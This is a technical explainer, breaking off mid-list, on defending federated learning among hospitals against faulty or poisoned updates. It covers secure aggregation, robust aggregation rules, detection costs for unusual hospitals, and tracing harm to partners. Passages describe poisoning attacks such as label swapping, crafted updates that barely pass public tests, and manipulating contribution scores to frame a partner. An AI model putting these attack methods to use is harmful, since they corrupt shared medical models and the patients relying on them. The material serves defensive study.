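The hospital also splits up a proof that its update passes the check. The other hospitals check their pieces and report to the coordinator, which uses error correction to overrule false reports. The hospitals then add up their shares of the valid updates, and the coordinator reconstructs only the sum. By the error-correction formula that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give, ten hospitals can tolerate two malicious members if nobody drops out, and tolerating one takes at least five hospitals.

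With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack. The system protects privacy even if the coordinator is malicious, but it relies on the coordinator to apply the test honestly. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the coordinator has no reason to let bad updates through, since it wants a good model.

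EIFFeL could stop the faulty hospital's −8, for instance with a test that compares each update's direction with one calculated from public X-rays. It can't directly run Krum or a median, because those rules compare updates with one another. The test is also public, so an attacker can design an update that barely passes. A public test also helps honest hospitals, because their software can run it before sending anything and catch a mislabelled export without any cryptography.

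A stronger kind of proof would show that the hospital ran the agreed training procedure on data it had committed to. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for federated learning. *SoK* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, finds that methods for verifying aggregation are comparatively mature, while proofs of training still require heavy computation and rarely scale to modern models. Even a perfect proof of training would not detect swapped labels, because the hospital's calculation would still be correct.

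### Two servers or overlapping groups

Two servers can also share the work so that neither sees an update. Hospital B might split its 5 into 17 for one server and −12 for the other. If A splits its 3 into −6 and 9, and C splits its 4 into 10 and −6, the servers' totals are 21 and −9, which add up to 12. The servers can use further protocols to compare updates jointly, but these are hard to design safely.

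*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) describes ELSA as combining this approach with range proofs. ELSA assumes that the two servers do not collude, and its range proofs let through the same mislabelled updates as RoFL's. Herath and colleagues consider ELSA less efficient than their own two-server method, which adds 56 milliseconds and about 1.1 MB per round.

Other two-server schemes have leaked the updates they were meant to hide. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldFL added the same random noise to every client's update before comparing them. With noise of 20, the updates 3, 5 and 4 become 23, 25 and 24. If Hospital A, whose update was 3, sees these values, it can work out the noise and subtract it from the others. Herath and colleagues showed that in another scheme, LSFL, one client colluding with one server could expose everyone's updates.

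Hospitals would also have to find two operators that are independent of each other. Lycklama and colleagues chose a single-server design because they think trust in two such operators is hard to arrange in practice. A consortium with two universities willing to run servers may find it easier than a phone company would.

FedGT keeps one coordinator and borrows group testing from medicine, where laboratories pool blood samples to run fewer tests. The coordinator uses secure aggregation to sum the updates within overlapping groups of clients, tests each sum on labelled cases, and infers which clients most likely caused the failures.

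Ten hospitals can be assigned to five groups this way. Five groups make ten possible pairs, so each hospital can join a different pair, and every group has four members. If the faulty hospital is in groups 1 and 2, those groups average about −1.25 and the other three about 1.0. Only one hospital belongs to both failing groups, so the coordinator can identify it. The coordinator can then average groups 3, 4 and 5, which together contain all nine honest hospitals (three of them twice).

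No combination of the five sums reveals a single hospital's update, but each update is now summed with three others instead of nine. Each hospital must also send its masked update twice. The coordinator needs enough labelled cases to tell a bad group from a good one, and it will still miss a backdoor if no test case carries the mark. Two bad hospitals can make the result ambiguous. If groups 1, 2 and 3 fail, three hospitals each belong to two of those groups, and any two of them could be responsible.

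### Hardware that records what ran

Secure enclaves, the protected processor areas that CrowdGuard uses, can also sign a statement of which code they ran. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026), formerly called VerifiableFL, uses these signed statements to make a whole training run auditable.

Existing protected areas usually rely on secret keys in memory, which attackers have repeatedly extracted through side channels such as timing patterns. A hospital with a stolen key could send any update and still appear to have run the right code. Guo and colleagues therefore propose "exclaves", which contain no secrets. A separate security chip holds the signing key, so the proof stays valid even if the machine's owner can read everything in memory.

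After each task, such as local training or aggregation, the exclave produces a signed record with hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the input, the code and the output. An auditor links the records into a graph by matching each output to the next task's input. If a hospital skips a cleaning step, changes its code or alters an update in transit, the graph has a wrong or missing link.

ExclaveFL slowed training by 5% to 11% across six models, with four clients on a commercial cloud. An earlier version of the paper reported an overhead of under 9%. Building the graph and verifying the signatures took 0.2 seconds for ten clients and 100 rounds. Exclaves require a small change to the processor's firmware that only the manufacturer can make, so the prototype imitates the change in software, with slightly weaker security.

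Guo and colleagues do not try to detect data poisoned before training. If a hospital's labels were swapped from the first day, every record would be in order. But in the ten-hospital example, the upgrade happened partway through training, so the fingerprint of the tenth hospital's dataset would change between rounds, and an auditor could ask why. This works only if the hospitals have agreed to keep their datasets fixed, since adding new patients also changes the fingerprint.

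Exclaves do not hide updates, but hospitals can combine them with secure aggregation. Ordinary protected hardware is designed to keep data secret, and it can run any detector on the hidden updates, including Krum and tests on labelled cases. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, running the server and all clients in protected virtual machines slowed training by 1% to 7%. Hospitals that use this hardware must trust its manufacturer and accept the risk that data will leak through side channels.

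Hospitals may also want proof that the coordinator treats them fairly. In CustodianFL, which flags unusually long updates, Han and colleagues have the server prove to clients that it ran the detector correctly. This protects hospitals from arbitrary exclusion, but the server still sees every update, so it does not protect them from a curious coordinator. The proof also does not show that the detector is effective. For example, a coordinator could prove that it applied a three-sigma rule to ten hospitals, even though that rule can never flag any of them.

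### The choice for a hospital consortium

A consortium can let the coordinator see the updates and require it by contract to keep them confidential, or it can pay for technology that hides them. The table shows who could read one hospital's update in a network of ten, and which checks on individual hospitals remain possible.

| Arrangement | Who could read one update | Checks on single hospitals |
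|---|---|---|
| Contract only | the coordinator | any |
| Pairwise masks | the nine other hospitals, or the coordinator and enough hospitals to rebuild the masks | none, or size with RoFL |
| Homomorphic encryption, one shared key | the coordinator and one hospital | none |
| EIFFeL, set for two malicious hospitals | any three other hospitals | any public test of one update |
| Two servers | both servers together | size with ELSA |
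| Five overlapping groups | the coordinator and three hospitals in one group | tests of group sums |
| Protected hardware | anyone who breaks its protection | any |

The case for relying on a contract rather than cryptography is that the coordinator can use every detector and test, and call a hospital whose update looks wrong. The documented failures in clinical federations are mistakes, which inspection is good at finding. The partners know one another, and the coordinator is often a hospital or university that already handles patient data. Cryptography needs specialist staff, and a badly designed scheme can still leak information, as ShieldFL did.

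The argument for technical protection is that a contract cannot stop an intruder from breaking into the coordinator's server and copying every update, and the hospitals might never find out. The risk matters more when the data are genomic or concern rare diseases, or when the coordinator is a company with its own interest in the data. McWeeney recommends homomorphic encryption mainly for highly sensitive projects. When both the data and the model are high-risk, McWeeney requires either encryption or differential privacy, which adds random noise to the updates.

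For most small consortia, a contract with a trusted coordinator seems the better choice, because hiding the updates would disable the checks most likely to catch a mislabelled export. If the partners can't accept that, protected hardware sacrifices the least, since the detectors can still run with modest overhead. With masks or encryption alone, the partners would have to rely on tests of the merged model and on each hospital's checks of its own data.

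## How reliable is detection among hospitals that differ?

Even a coordinator that can read every update may mistake an honest hospital for a faulty one. Suppose the tenth hospital in the example treats only children and has no software fault. The model has learned mostly from adults' X-rays and makes larger errors on children's, so this hospital sends 3.0 while the other nine send values around 1.0. The median is still 1.0 and the median absolute deviation is still 0.1, so the hospital scores 2.0 / 0.148, or 13.5. A filter that rejects every score above 3 would exclude it, along with the faulty update of −8, which scores 61.

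### What exclusion costs

If all ten hospitals are honest, the correct result is their mean, 1.2. The median and Krum return 1.0 and the trimmed mean returns 1.025, so the children's hospital has almost no effect on the result under these rules, even without a separate filter.

The effect on patients depends on what the parameter does. Suppose the best value is 1.0 for the nine other hospitals and 3.0 for the children's hospital, and a hospital's error is the squared distance from its own best value. Including the children's hospital gives a shared value of 1.2, with an error of 0.04 at each of the nine and 3.24 at the children's hospital. Excluding it gives a shared value of 1.0, with no error at the nine and an error of 4.0 at the children's hospital. Exclusion therefore raises the error at the children's hospital by 23% and removes a very small error at each of the others.

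The loss is greater for a parameter that matters only for children. Suppose the parameter starts 2.0 away from its best value. In each round, the children's hospital sends the remaining distance and the nine other hospitals send 0. Plain averaging closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each round, and 90% of the original gap after 22 rounds. The median is 0 in every round, so the model never learns the parameter.

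False alarms would be common in practice. Against one backdoor attack, FedMAST caught 96.5% of bad updates and wrongly flagged 16% of good ones. At those rates, if one update in 100 is bad, only about 6% of flagged updates will be bad.

Reputation scores do not solve this problem, because they work best when false alarms fall on different hospitals at random. The children's hospital would trigger the filter in every round, so the coordinator would soon exclude it permanently.

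Comparing each hospital with its own past is fairer, because a hospital that has always sent updates of about 3.0 shows no sudden change. But this comparison cannot show whether a hospital's labels were wrong from the start.

Sameera and colleagues designed GShield for clients whose data differ, and report that it improved accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65%. However, GShield's baseline comes from the dense group of clients, and a single children's hospital would probably fall outside that group. The baseline would then describe only the other nine hospitals.

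### Rare cases in experiments

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a digit classifier on 20 honest clients with different data. Each digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with the three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. Those digits must also have dominated the test images, because recognising three digits out of ten would give at most 30% accuracy on a balanced test.

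The same researchers had seen a similar failure among clients with similar data, where larger batches could fix it. Larger batches do not help when the clients' data really differ, because each client's update reflects its own patients more precisely but remains just as far from the other updates.

Some robust rules barely reduce accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared rules on small photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Overall accuracy does not show which images were misclassified, so a small loss could still fall mostly on one group.

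Li and colleagues measure harm to groups directly, using measures such as the difference in sensitivity between two groups. If a model finds 170 of 180 adults with pneumonia but only 10 of 20 children, the difference is 94% − 50%, or 44 percentage points. In their attacks, malicious clients falsify a sensitive attribute such as sex in their records, disturb their updates, or do both. Existing robust rules failed to protect accuracy and fairness together, even when combined with a defence designed for fairness. However, attackers caused the harm in these experiments, not a filter that excluded a group's honest hospital.

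### Error that no rule can remove

A better rule cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose the coordinator receives the nine ordinary values and one 3.0. If the tenth hospital is honest, the correct result is 1.2. If it is malicious, the correct result is the mean of the other nine, 1.0. The coordinator sees the same ten numbers in both cases, so any result must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them, and the best compromise is 1.1, which is wrong by exactly 0.1 in either case.

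If the unusual hospital sends 5.0, the two correct results are 1.4 and 1.0, and the unavoidable error doubles to 0.2. The error is also 0.2 if two hospitals send 3.0 and the coordinator must allow for both being malicious.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version. For any training method, there are cases in which the remaining error is at least of the order of

δζ² / μ,

where δ is the share of bad clients, ζ² is the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean, and μ measures how strongly the data pull the parameters towards the best value. The proof uses honest error functions that are smooth and bowl-shaped. It also assumes that the same clients are bad throughout and may send anything.

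Longer training does not reduce this error, because the difference between a children's hospital and a general hospital persists from round to round. The earlier bound concerned random noise in the updates, which averages out over several rounds.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, argue that a single fixed limit on honest differences is unrealistic. Even in simple linear regression, the differences can grow without bound as the model moves away from its best value. They assume instead that the average squared difference between the honest gradients and their mean is at most

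G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)².

G² is the disagreement that can remain when the mean gradient is zero, and B² controls how fast disagreement may grow with the mean gradient. For smooth, strongly convex problems with G above zero, they prove that protection is impossible if the share of bad clients reaches 1/(2 + B²). Below that share, the remaining error is at least

(1 / 8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G²,

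for f bad clients out of n. The table gives the middle factor for ten hospitals.

| Bad hospitals | B² must be below | Factor if B² = 0 | Factor if B² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | no protection possible |

One unusual hospital does not bring a network near the limit. The honest values, including the children's hospital's, have a mean of 1.2 and an average squared distance of 0.37 from that mean. Dividing 0.37 by 1.2² gives 0.26. If B² were 0.26 throughout training, the limit would be 44%, which allows four bad hospitals out of ten.

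More extreme differences between clients can greatly reduce the share of bad clients that robust rules tolerate. Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of only one digit and added between one and nine bad clients. All four robust rules they tested failed once there were four bad clients, just over a quarter of the total. The older theory had put the limit at one half.

The lower bound doesn't apply if the model is flexible enough to fit every hospital's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero at the same point, so an attacker who keeps sending harmful updates stands out late in training. A large network might manage this for adults and children, whose X-rays look different. It would be harder if two hospitals label the same finding differently, as with the annotators who mistook blood for active tumour. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training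 can reach the best value in the flexible case, but only if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where c measures the quality of the rule. With c = 1 and one bad hospital in ten, B² must be below 0.17, so the example's 0.26 is too high.

The coordinator can also use information from outside the updates. Testing the 3.0 update on labelled X-rays of children, or asking the hospital about its patients, may help it tell the two explanations apart.

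### Mixing updates before combining them

Bucketing makes updates more alike before a robust rule combines them. The coordinator shuffles the clients in each round, divides them into small groups, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages.

Averaging updates in random pairs before taking the median works well when many clients differ from one another. Suppose six hospitals send an update of 1 and four send −1. The mean is 0.2, but the median is 1. If the coordinator pairs the hospitals at random and averages each pair, the median of the five averages is 0 in 95% of possible pairings, much closer to the mean.

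Bucketing is less useful when only one hospital is unusual. For the parameter that only the children's hospital needs, one pair averages 1.0 and the other four average 0, so the median is still 0. Two groups of five average 0.4 and 0, with a median of 0.2, which is the correct mean. But one faulty hospital could then spoil one of the two averages. Even with pairs, three bad hospitals out of ten can spoil three of the five averages, a majority.

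Karimireddy and colleagues tested averaging client updates in pairs on handwritten digits, first with no bad clients and then with five out of 25. The bad clients all copied the same honest client to give its update too much weight. No filter can pick out such a copy by its content, because an honest client sent the same update. The table gives accuracy in percent for clients with different data.

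| Rule | No bad clients | No bad clients, with pairs | Five copying clients | Five copying clients, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Grouping updates in pairs helped every rule that had done badly, but none of those rules clearly beat the plain mean. An attacker who only copies an honest client can't move the mean far.

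*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses nearest neighbours instead of random groups. The coordinator replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. Suppose eight ordinary hospitals send values that add up to 8.0, the children's hospital sends 3.0, and a faulty hospital sends −8. With f = 1, each average leaves out the most distant update. The average for each of the nine honest hospitals leaves out the −8 and equals 11.0 / 9 = 1.22. The faulty hospital's average leaves out the 3.0 and equals 0. The median of the ten averages is therefore 1.22, the same as the honest mean, whereas the median without mixing is 1.0.

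If no hospital is faulty but the coordinator still sets f = 1, the nine ordinary hospitals now leave out the children's hospital and get 1.0, and the median is also 1.0. Nearest-neighbour mixing therefore protects an unusual hospital only when a more extreme update is left out instead. A subtle attacker's update would not be more extreme, so the children's hospital would be left out.

The theory gives little reassurance for small networks. Mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient κ, which limits its squared error relative to the honest spread, to at most

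8f / (n − f) × (κ + 1).

When one hospital in ten is bad, this formula improves on κ only if κ was above 8. Krum's coefficient is already below 7 without mixing, so the formula gives no improvement for Krum. The formula becomes useful when bad hospitals are a much smaller share of the network.

Mixing did better in tests than this formula suggests. Allouah and colleagues divided digits very unevenly among 17 clients, including four attackers, and tried five attacks. Without attackers, accuracy was 98.0%. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the five attacks.

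| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

When the bad clients only swapped labels, accuracy with mixing was between 93% and 95% for all four rules. Bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst result, probably because random groups can spread bad updates over more of the averages.

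Another way to treat unusual hospitals more gently is to keep part of each update. FLTrust ignores an update at right angles to the coordinator's own update. At a middle setting, the basic method of Xiao and colleagues keeps half of such an update and replaces the other half with a step of the same size in a reference direction, so an unusual hospital retains some influence. In the version designed to resist attacks, the reference comes from vetted data, so the partners should make sure those data include children.

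### Benchmarks and attackers who know the defence

Most comparisons of defences come from researchers proposing a new one. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader benchmark, FLPoison. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on two image collections, with two training methods and two levels of difference between clients, for 2,040 combinations in total.

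Ten of the 17 defences assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, according to the benchmark's classification. The strongest attacks also varied between the collections, so a defence that does well on one may fail on another. Small coordinated biases were among the most effective attacks on handwritten digits, while random noise and reversed updates did more damage on photographs.

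Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that research has concentrated on clients with different class frequencies or amounts of data. Researchers have paid less attention to differences in the images themselves and in data quality. Hospitals differ in all of these ways, including in the scanners they use and how carefully they label their data.

Ergisi and colleagues, who propose PRODIGY, ran the test closest in size to a small hospital network. They divided photographs very unevenly among ten clients, three of which were attackers. The attackers knew the rule for combining updates and every honest update, and in two kinds of attack they adjusted the attack's strength to shift the result as far as possible. All the older rules used nearest-neighbour mixing. The table gives final accuracy in percent with ten local training steps and client momentum. Guessing would give 10%.

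| Rule | No attack | Swapped labels | Reversed updates | Reversed average, enlarged | Small coordinated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 69.9 | 55.2 | 64.0 | 10.0 | 23.6 |
| Median | 76.9 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 15.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.0 | 63.5 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 11.3 |
| Geometric median | 76.7 | 68.9 | 51.3 | 68.2 | 12.1 |
| Krum | 70.1 | 52.3 | 39.6 | 63.0 | 18.8 |
| Centred clipping | 76.5 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 36.5 | 25.5 |
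| PRODIGY | 66.2 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 66.1 | 57.2 |

No rule was best throughout. PRODIGY was the only one to withstand the small coordinated bias, but it did worse than plain averaging against reversed updates. Differences of a few points mean little, because the figures are reported without a margin of error and plain averaging reached 75.3% with no attack and no client momentum.

Reversed updates were hard to catch because the honest clients' updates differed so much from one another. In one round that Ergisi and colleagues examined, a malicious update was closer to an honest one than another honest update was, so a distance-based filter would have flagged the wrong client.

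Defenses worked better against swapped labels when clients' data differed in appearance. Ergisi and colleagues also ran tests on characters handwritten by real people, divided among 20 clients, six of them malicious. Swapped labels reduced accuracy under plain averaging from about 88% to 67%, while four of the older rules, combined with mixing, kept it at about 84%. The small coordinated bias still reduced most of these rules to about 6%, while PRODIGY stayed at 83%. Differences in handwriting probably represent differences between scanners better than giving each client only a few classes does.

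Plain averaging may be the right choice against some label errors. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if clients' data differ enough and attackers can only change labels, no rule can improve on the mean's error by more than a constant factor. Such attackers cannot send arbitrary updates, because their updates must still come from training.

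This is consistent with the example of the ten hospitals, where the honest values lie within 0.2 of 1.0 and a robust rule can remove the −8 while losing almost no honest information. If the honest values ranged from −8 to 10, removing the −8 could mean removing an honest hospital.

### Are the assumed attackers realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on poisoning assumes far too many malicious clients, often 20% to 50% of the network. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic for attackers who alter data and 0.01% for those who take over devices and alter updates directly. At those levels, plain averaging still trained useful models, although accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 81.4% with altered data and to 73.4% with altered updates.

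These percentages cannot apply to ten hospitals, where one bad partner is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat networks of organisations separately. In their simulations with 50 clients, poisoned data had no effect even on plain averaging. They argued, rather than showed by experiment, that altered updates are unlikely to be a major risk, because hospitals and banks sign contracts and have professionals to maintain their software.

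The result for 50 clients is weak evidence about a network of ten. If 49 hospitals send 1.0 and one sends −8, the mean is 0.82 and training continues almost normally. If nine send 1.0 and one sends −8, the mean is 0.1. Ergisi and colleagues also tested two bad clients among 20, the same share as one hospital in ten. Against the small coordinated bias, the older rules with mixing reached 50% to 54% on photographs, compared with 70% for PRODIGY.

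Contracts and professional maintenance make deliberate sabotage less likely, but they do not prevent mistakes, and maintenance can cause them, as when a routine software upgrade swaps labels. A contract also does not bind an intruder. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that, for detection, a deliberate attack on general accuracy looks the same as an arbitrary system failure. Their study does not cover backdoors.

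Their criticism is stronger on collusion and on knowledge of other hospitals' updates. It is hard to imagine three out of ten hospitals in a clinical consortium conspiring against the rest, and a hospital does not normally see its partners' updates. However, with equal weights and plain averaging, a hospital can work out the average of the other nine updates by subtracting its own contribution from the published result.

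A reasonable test with ten hospitals would include one harmful hospital, or two in case two happen to be harmful at once. It would first simulate a single hospital that swaps labels, then one that knows the detection rule and adapts to it. A defence that fails only against three colluding hospitals with full knowledge may still be good enough.

### Tests on medical data

Most of these tests used digits and everyday photographs, and there is less evidence from medical data. The FLTrust experiment on colorectal cancer tissue showed that attacks can work on medical images, but its simulated clients shared one image collection and did not differ in scanners and patients as real hospitals do.

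Malkani's study is more informative because its data came from separate institutions and stayed divided by institution. It also gives the best indication of the harm a false exclusion might do, since accuracy on heart disease fell by at least 15 percentage points without the largest hospital. Excluding a small, unusual hospital would probably reduce accuracy less overall, with the loss concentrated among its own patients.

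Alkhunaizi and colleagues proposed a defence designed for medical images, distance-based outlier suppression, in a 2022 conference paper cited in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of how differing data affect federated learning. A method that treats an update's distance from the others as a sign of harm has the same difficulty with an honest children's hospital, even if it is designed for medical images.

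A consortium can test a detector on its own data before using it to exclude updates. The coordinator can run the detector for the first 20 rounds without excluding anyone and record which hospitals it flags. If the detector flags the same hospital in most rounds, the partners can check that hospital's labels and compare its patients with those at the other hospitals. If these checks explain the score, the coordinator can set a separate threshold for that hospital based on its own history. The partners can also swap labels in a copy of one hospital's data and check whether the detector flags the resulting update. Both trials would give the partners better figures than published benchmarks, and a hospital could use the records to contest a later exclusion.

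## Can the harm be traced to a partner and repaired?

Suppose none of the checks detected the swapped labels. The ten hospitals release their pneumonia detector, it classifies a sick patient's X-ray as healthy, and the patient goes home untreated. The other partners suspect the tenth hospital. Attribution means showing which client's updates caused an observed harm, and a high anomaly score is not enough to prove this.

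An update can be unusual but harmless, like the 3.0 from the children's hospital. A wrong update can leave the model unchanged, since the median is 1.0 with or without the −8. An update can also change the model without causing this missed diagnosis, because a detector trained by nine hospitals that made no errors would still miss some patients.

| Finding | Main evidence | What else could explain it |
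|---|---|---|
| The update looked unusual | anomaly scores | unusual patients |
| It changed the model | signed updates, saved models, gate results | a change that did no harm, or that later rounds undid |
| It caused the harm | reruns without the fault, tracing from the missed case | chance, another partner, the coordinator |

### Who sent what

Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that any response to an incident depends on evidence that others can verify, showing who acted, what changed and when. If each hospital signs its updates and the coordinator time-stamps them on arrival, the tenth hospital can hardly deny having sent −8 in round 40. But the signature does not prove that the hospital knew about the update, because an intruder on its network could have used its signing key.

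The coordinator may also be at fault. Mohammed and colleagues point out that a compromised server can change the clients' weights or send different models to different clients. Any partner with the signed updates can recompute the average. The ten updates average 0.1, so if the published model moved by a different amount, the coordinator needs to explain the difference.

*Enhancing Federated Learning Through Distributed Ledger Technology Integration* (Romandini, 2025) proposes keeping such records on a distributed ledger, a database that many parties copy so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Ten hospitals could get much of the benefit more cheaply if the coordinator sent all of them a digital fingerprint of each round's records.

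The partners can also use the saved updates to recalculate any round without the tenth hospital. This takes seconds but shows only the immediate effect of the fault.

### Tracing back from a missed case

FLForensics starts from a misclassified input and works back to the clients. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, have the server save the model and all updates every ten rounds. For an input x that the model wrongly gave the label y, client i's influence score is

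sᵢ = −Σ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ,ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the saved rounds, αₜ is the step size, wₜ the model, gₜ,ᵢ the client's update and ℓ the loss for the wrong answer. A positive score means that the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely. Suppose that raising our one parameter by 1 raises the loss for "healthy" on the missed X-ray by 0.5. With a step size of 1, a hospital that sent 1.0 scores −0.5 and the tenth hospital scores +4.0.

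In their experiments, Jia and colleagues first scale every update to length 1, which would turn these scores into −0.5 and +0.5. The scaled score shows the direction in which a hospital pushed the model but not how hard, so it can't be used as a basis for dividing damages.

An honest hospital with mostly healthy patients may also score high, because its updates make the model more likely to label any X-ray "healthy". FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s′, for another input with the same label, such as a random image. The honest hospital scores high on both inputs, while an attacker scores high mainly on the misclassified one. The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average s is positive. It classifies a group as malicious if its ratio s′/s is no higher than the ratio for all the kept groups combined.

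In tests with 40 or 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious, FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest ones. The tests covered three targeted attacks and used four image datasets and one dataset of tweets.

The procedure does not work for ten hospitals. Its groups need at least seven members, so ten hospitals can form only one group, and a single faulty hospital cannot form its own. If the group consists of honest hospitals with negative scores, the threshold formula divides zero by zero. The partners would have to read the ten pairs of scores themselves.

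The procedure also flags someone as an attacker whenever any group has a positive average, because at least one group is always at or below the combined ratio. Jia and colleagues add a separate check for whether the input was an attacker's target. It correctly classified 48 of 50 targets and 49 of 50 other errors.

FLForensics failed against general sabotage, where the misclassified input is ordinary. Swapped labels also do general damage, so they may defeat it too. Using a real healthy X-ray as the second input might help, since swapped labels make the model more likely to classify it as "pneumonia", but the experiments did not test this. *TraceFL* (2023) instead finds the neurons that mattered most for a prediction and estimates how much each client contributed to them.

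### Running the training again

The most direct test of causation is to retrain the model without the suspected fault and see whether the harm disappears. The partners first have to decide what to replace the fault with. Suppose the released model detects 82% of pneumonia cases, a model trained without the tenth hospital detects 84%, and one trained with that hospital's labels corrected detects 90%. Leaving the hospital out gives a loss of only 2 percentage points, because it also removes the hospital's good data. If the complaint is that the hospital should have sent correct labels, the loss is 8 points.

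Two runs on the same data can also give different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats a run's output as the expected output for those data plus noise from the data order and the random starting values. Guo and colleagues warn that repeating a training run may not reproduce the original model.

Suppose sensitivity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With k runs on each side, the 95% margin on the difference is

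1.96 × 2 × √(2/k) points.

Comparing one run with the fault to one without gives a margin of error of 5.5 points, so a fall of 8 points is detectable. Detecting a fall of 2 points takes eight runs with the fault and eight without. At five hours per run, roughly the time NVIDIA's 100-round benchmark took without encryption, those 16 runs would occupy the hospitals' machines for 80 hours. The limited number of test cases adds uncertainty.

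For a single patient, the partners can count how many runs miss the finding on the X-ray. Suppose nine of ten runs with the fault miss it, compared with three of ten without the fault. Then at most three of every nine misses would have happened anyway, so the fault probably caused this one. If the fault had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. If five of the ten runs without the fault had missed the finding, the result would be inconclusive.

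Influence functions use gradients to estimate, without retraining, how the model would change if certain data were left out. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites research showing that they can measure something different from the result of retraining. They are still useful for choosing which retraining run to do first.

### Two faults, or one that grows

Suppose the detector misses the patient whenever the average update is below 0.5. Eight hospitals send 1.0, and hospitals A and B send −2 each, so the average is 0.4. Removing either A or B raises the average to 0.67. A rerun without A therefore makes A look like the sole cause, although both updates were needed to cause the harm.

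If hospitals A and B each send −8, the average is −0.8. Leaving out either one raises the average only to 0, so the detector still misses the patient and each hospital can claim that it made no difference. The partners would have to leave out both at once to find the cause.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) makes the general point that leaving out one client overlooks interactions between clients, whereas the Shapley value includes them. Client k's Shapley value is

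φₖ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes k, v(S) is the harm or performance of the model that S would train, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. If the other eight hospitals are always present, A and B each get half of the harm in both examples. The equal split comes from the symmetry of their updates and would be the same if A had been careless and B had been hacked.

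Calculating exact Shapley values by retraining would require a model for every possible group of clients. Ten hospitals can form 1,023 groups, so at five hours per model, the training would take seven months. *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) instead calculates exact values for each round. This is feasible for a small network because the server can combine saved updates without retraining. On skin-lesion images with nine clients, *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) found that a round-by-round estimate had an error of 0.024 against the true Shapley values, compared with 1.384 for leaving out one client.

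Contribution scores are weak evidence in a dispute. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) compared eight rules for combining client updates. In several tests on small photographs, a client's share of the total contribution varied between rules by 5 to 7 percentage points. When the server picked a rule at random every round, the share varied between runs by about 1 point or less. But Geimer and colleagues judged the scores' accuracy by the size of each client's dataset. By that standard, a hospital with 2,000 mislabelled X-rays would count as a large contributor.

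A partner can also manipulate the scores. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) designed an attack in which one client crafts its updates to lower another's score. If low scores led to penalties, a hospital could use such an attack to frame a partner.

Round-by-round scores also miss the harm a fault causes when later rounds amplify it. Suppose a model has one parameter, which can settle at 1 (a good model) or −1 (a poor one), and honest updates push it towards whichever is nearer. The parameter is at 0.1 when a faulty update moves it to −0.1. Honest updates then move it another 0.9, to −1. Adding up the movements assigns 82% of the decline to the honest hospitals, but without the fault the model would have ended at 1. To show this, a rerun has to start before the first faulty update.

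The model can also affect the training data. If doctors use an early version to help label new X-rays, its mistakes may end up in honest hospitals' data, and rerunning the training on that data would reproduce some of the harm.

### Repairing the model

Once the partners suspect a released model, they can repair it in five steps:

1. They stop using it for the affected diagnoses, tell every clinic that has a copy, and preserve all records.
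2. The coordinator returns to a model saved before the first suspect round.
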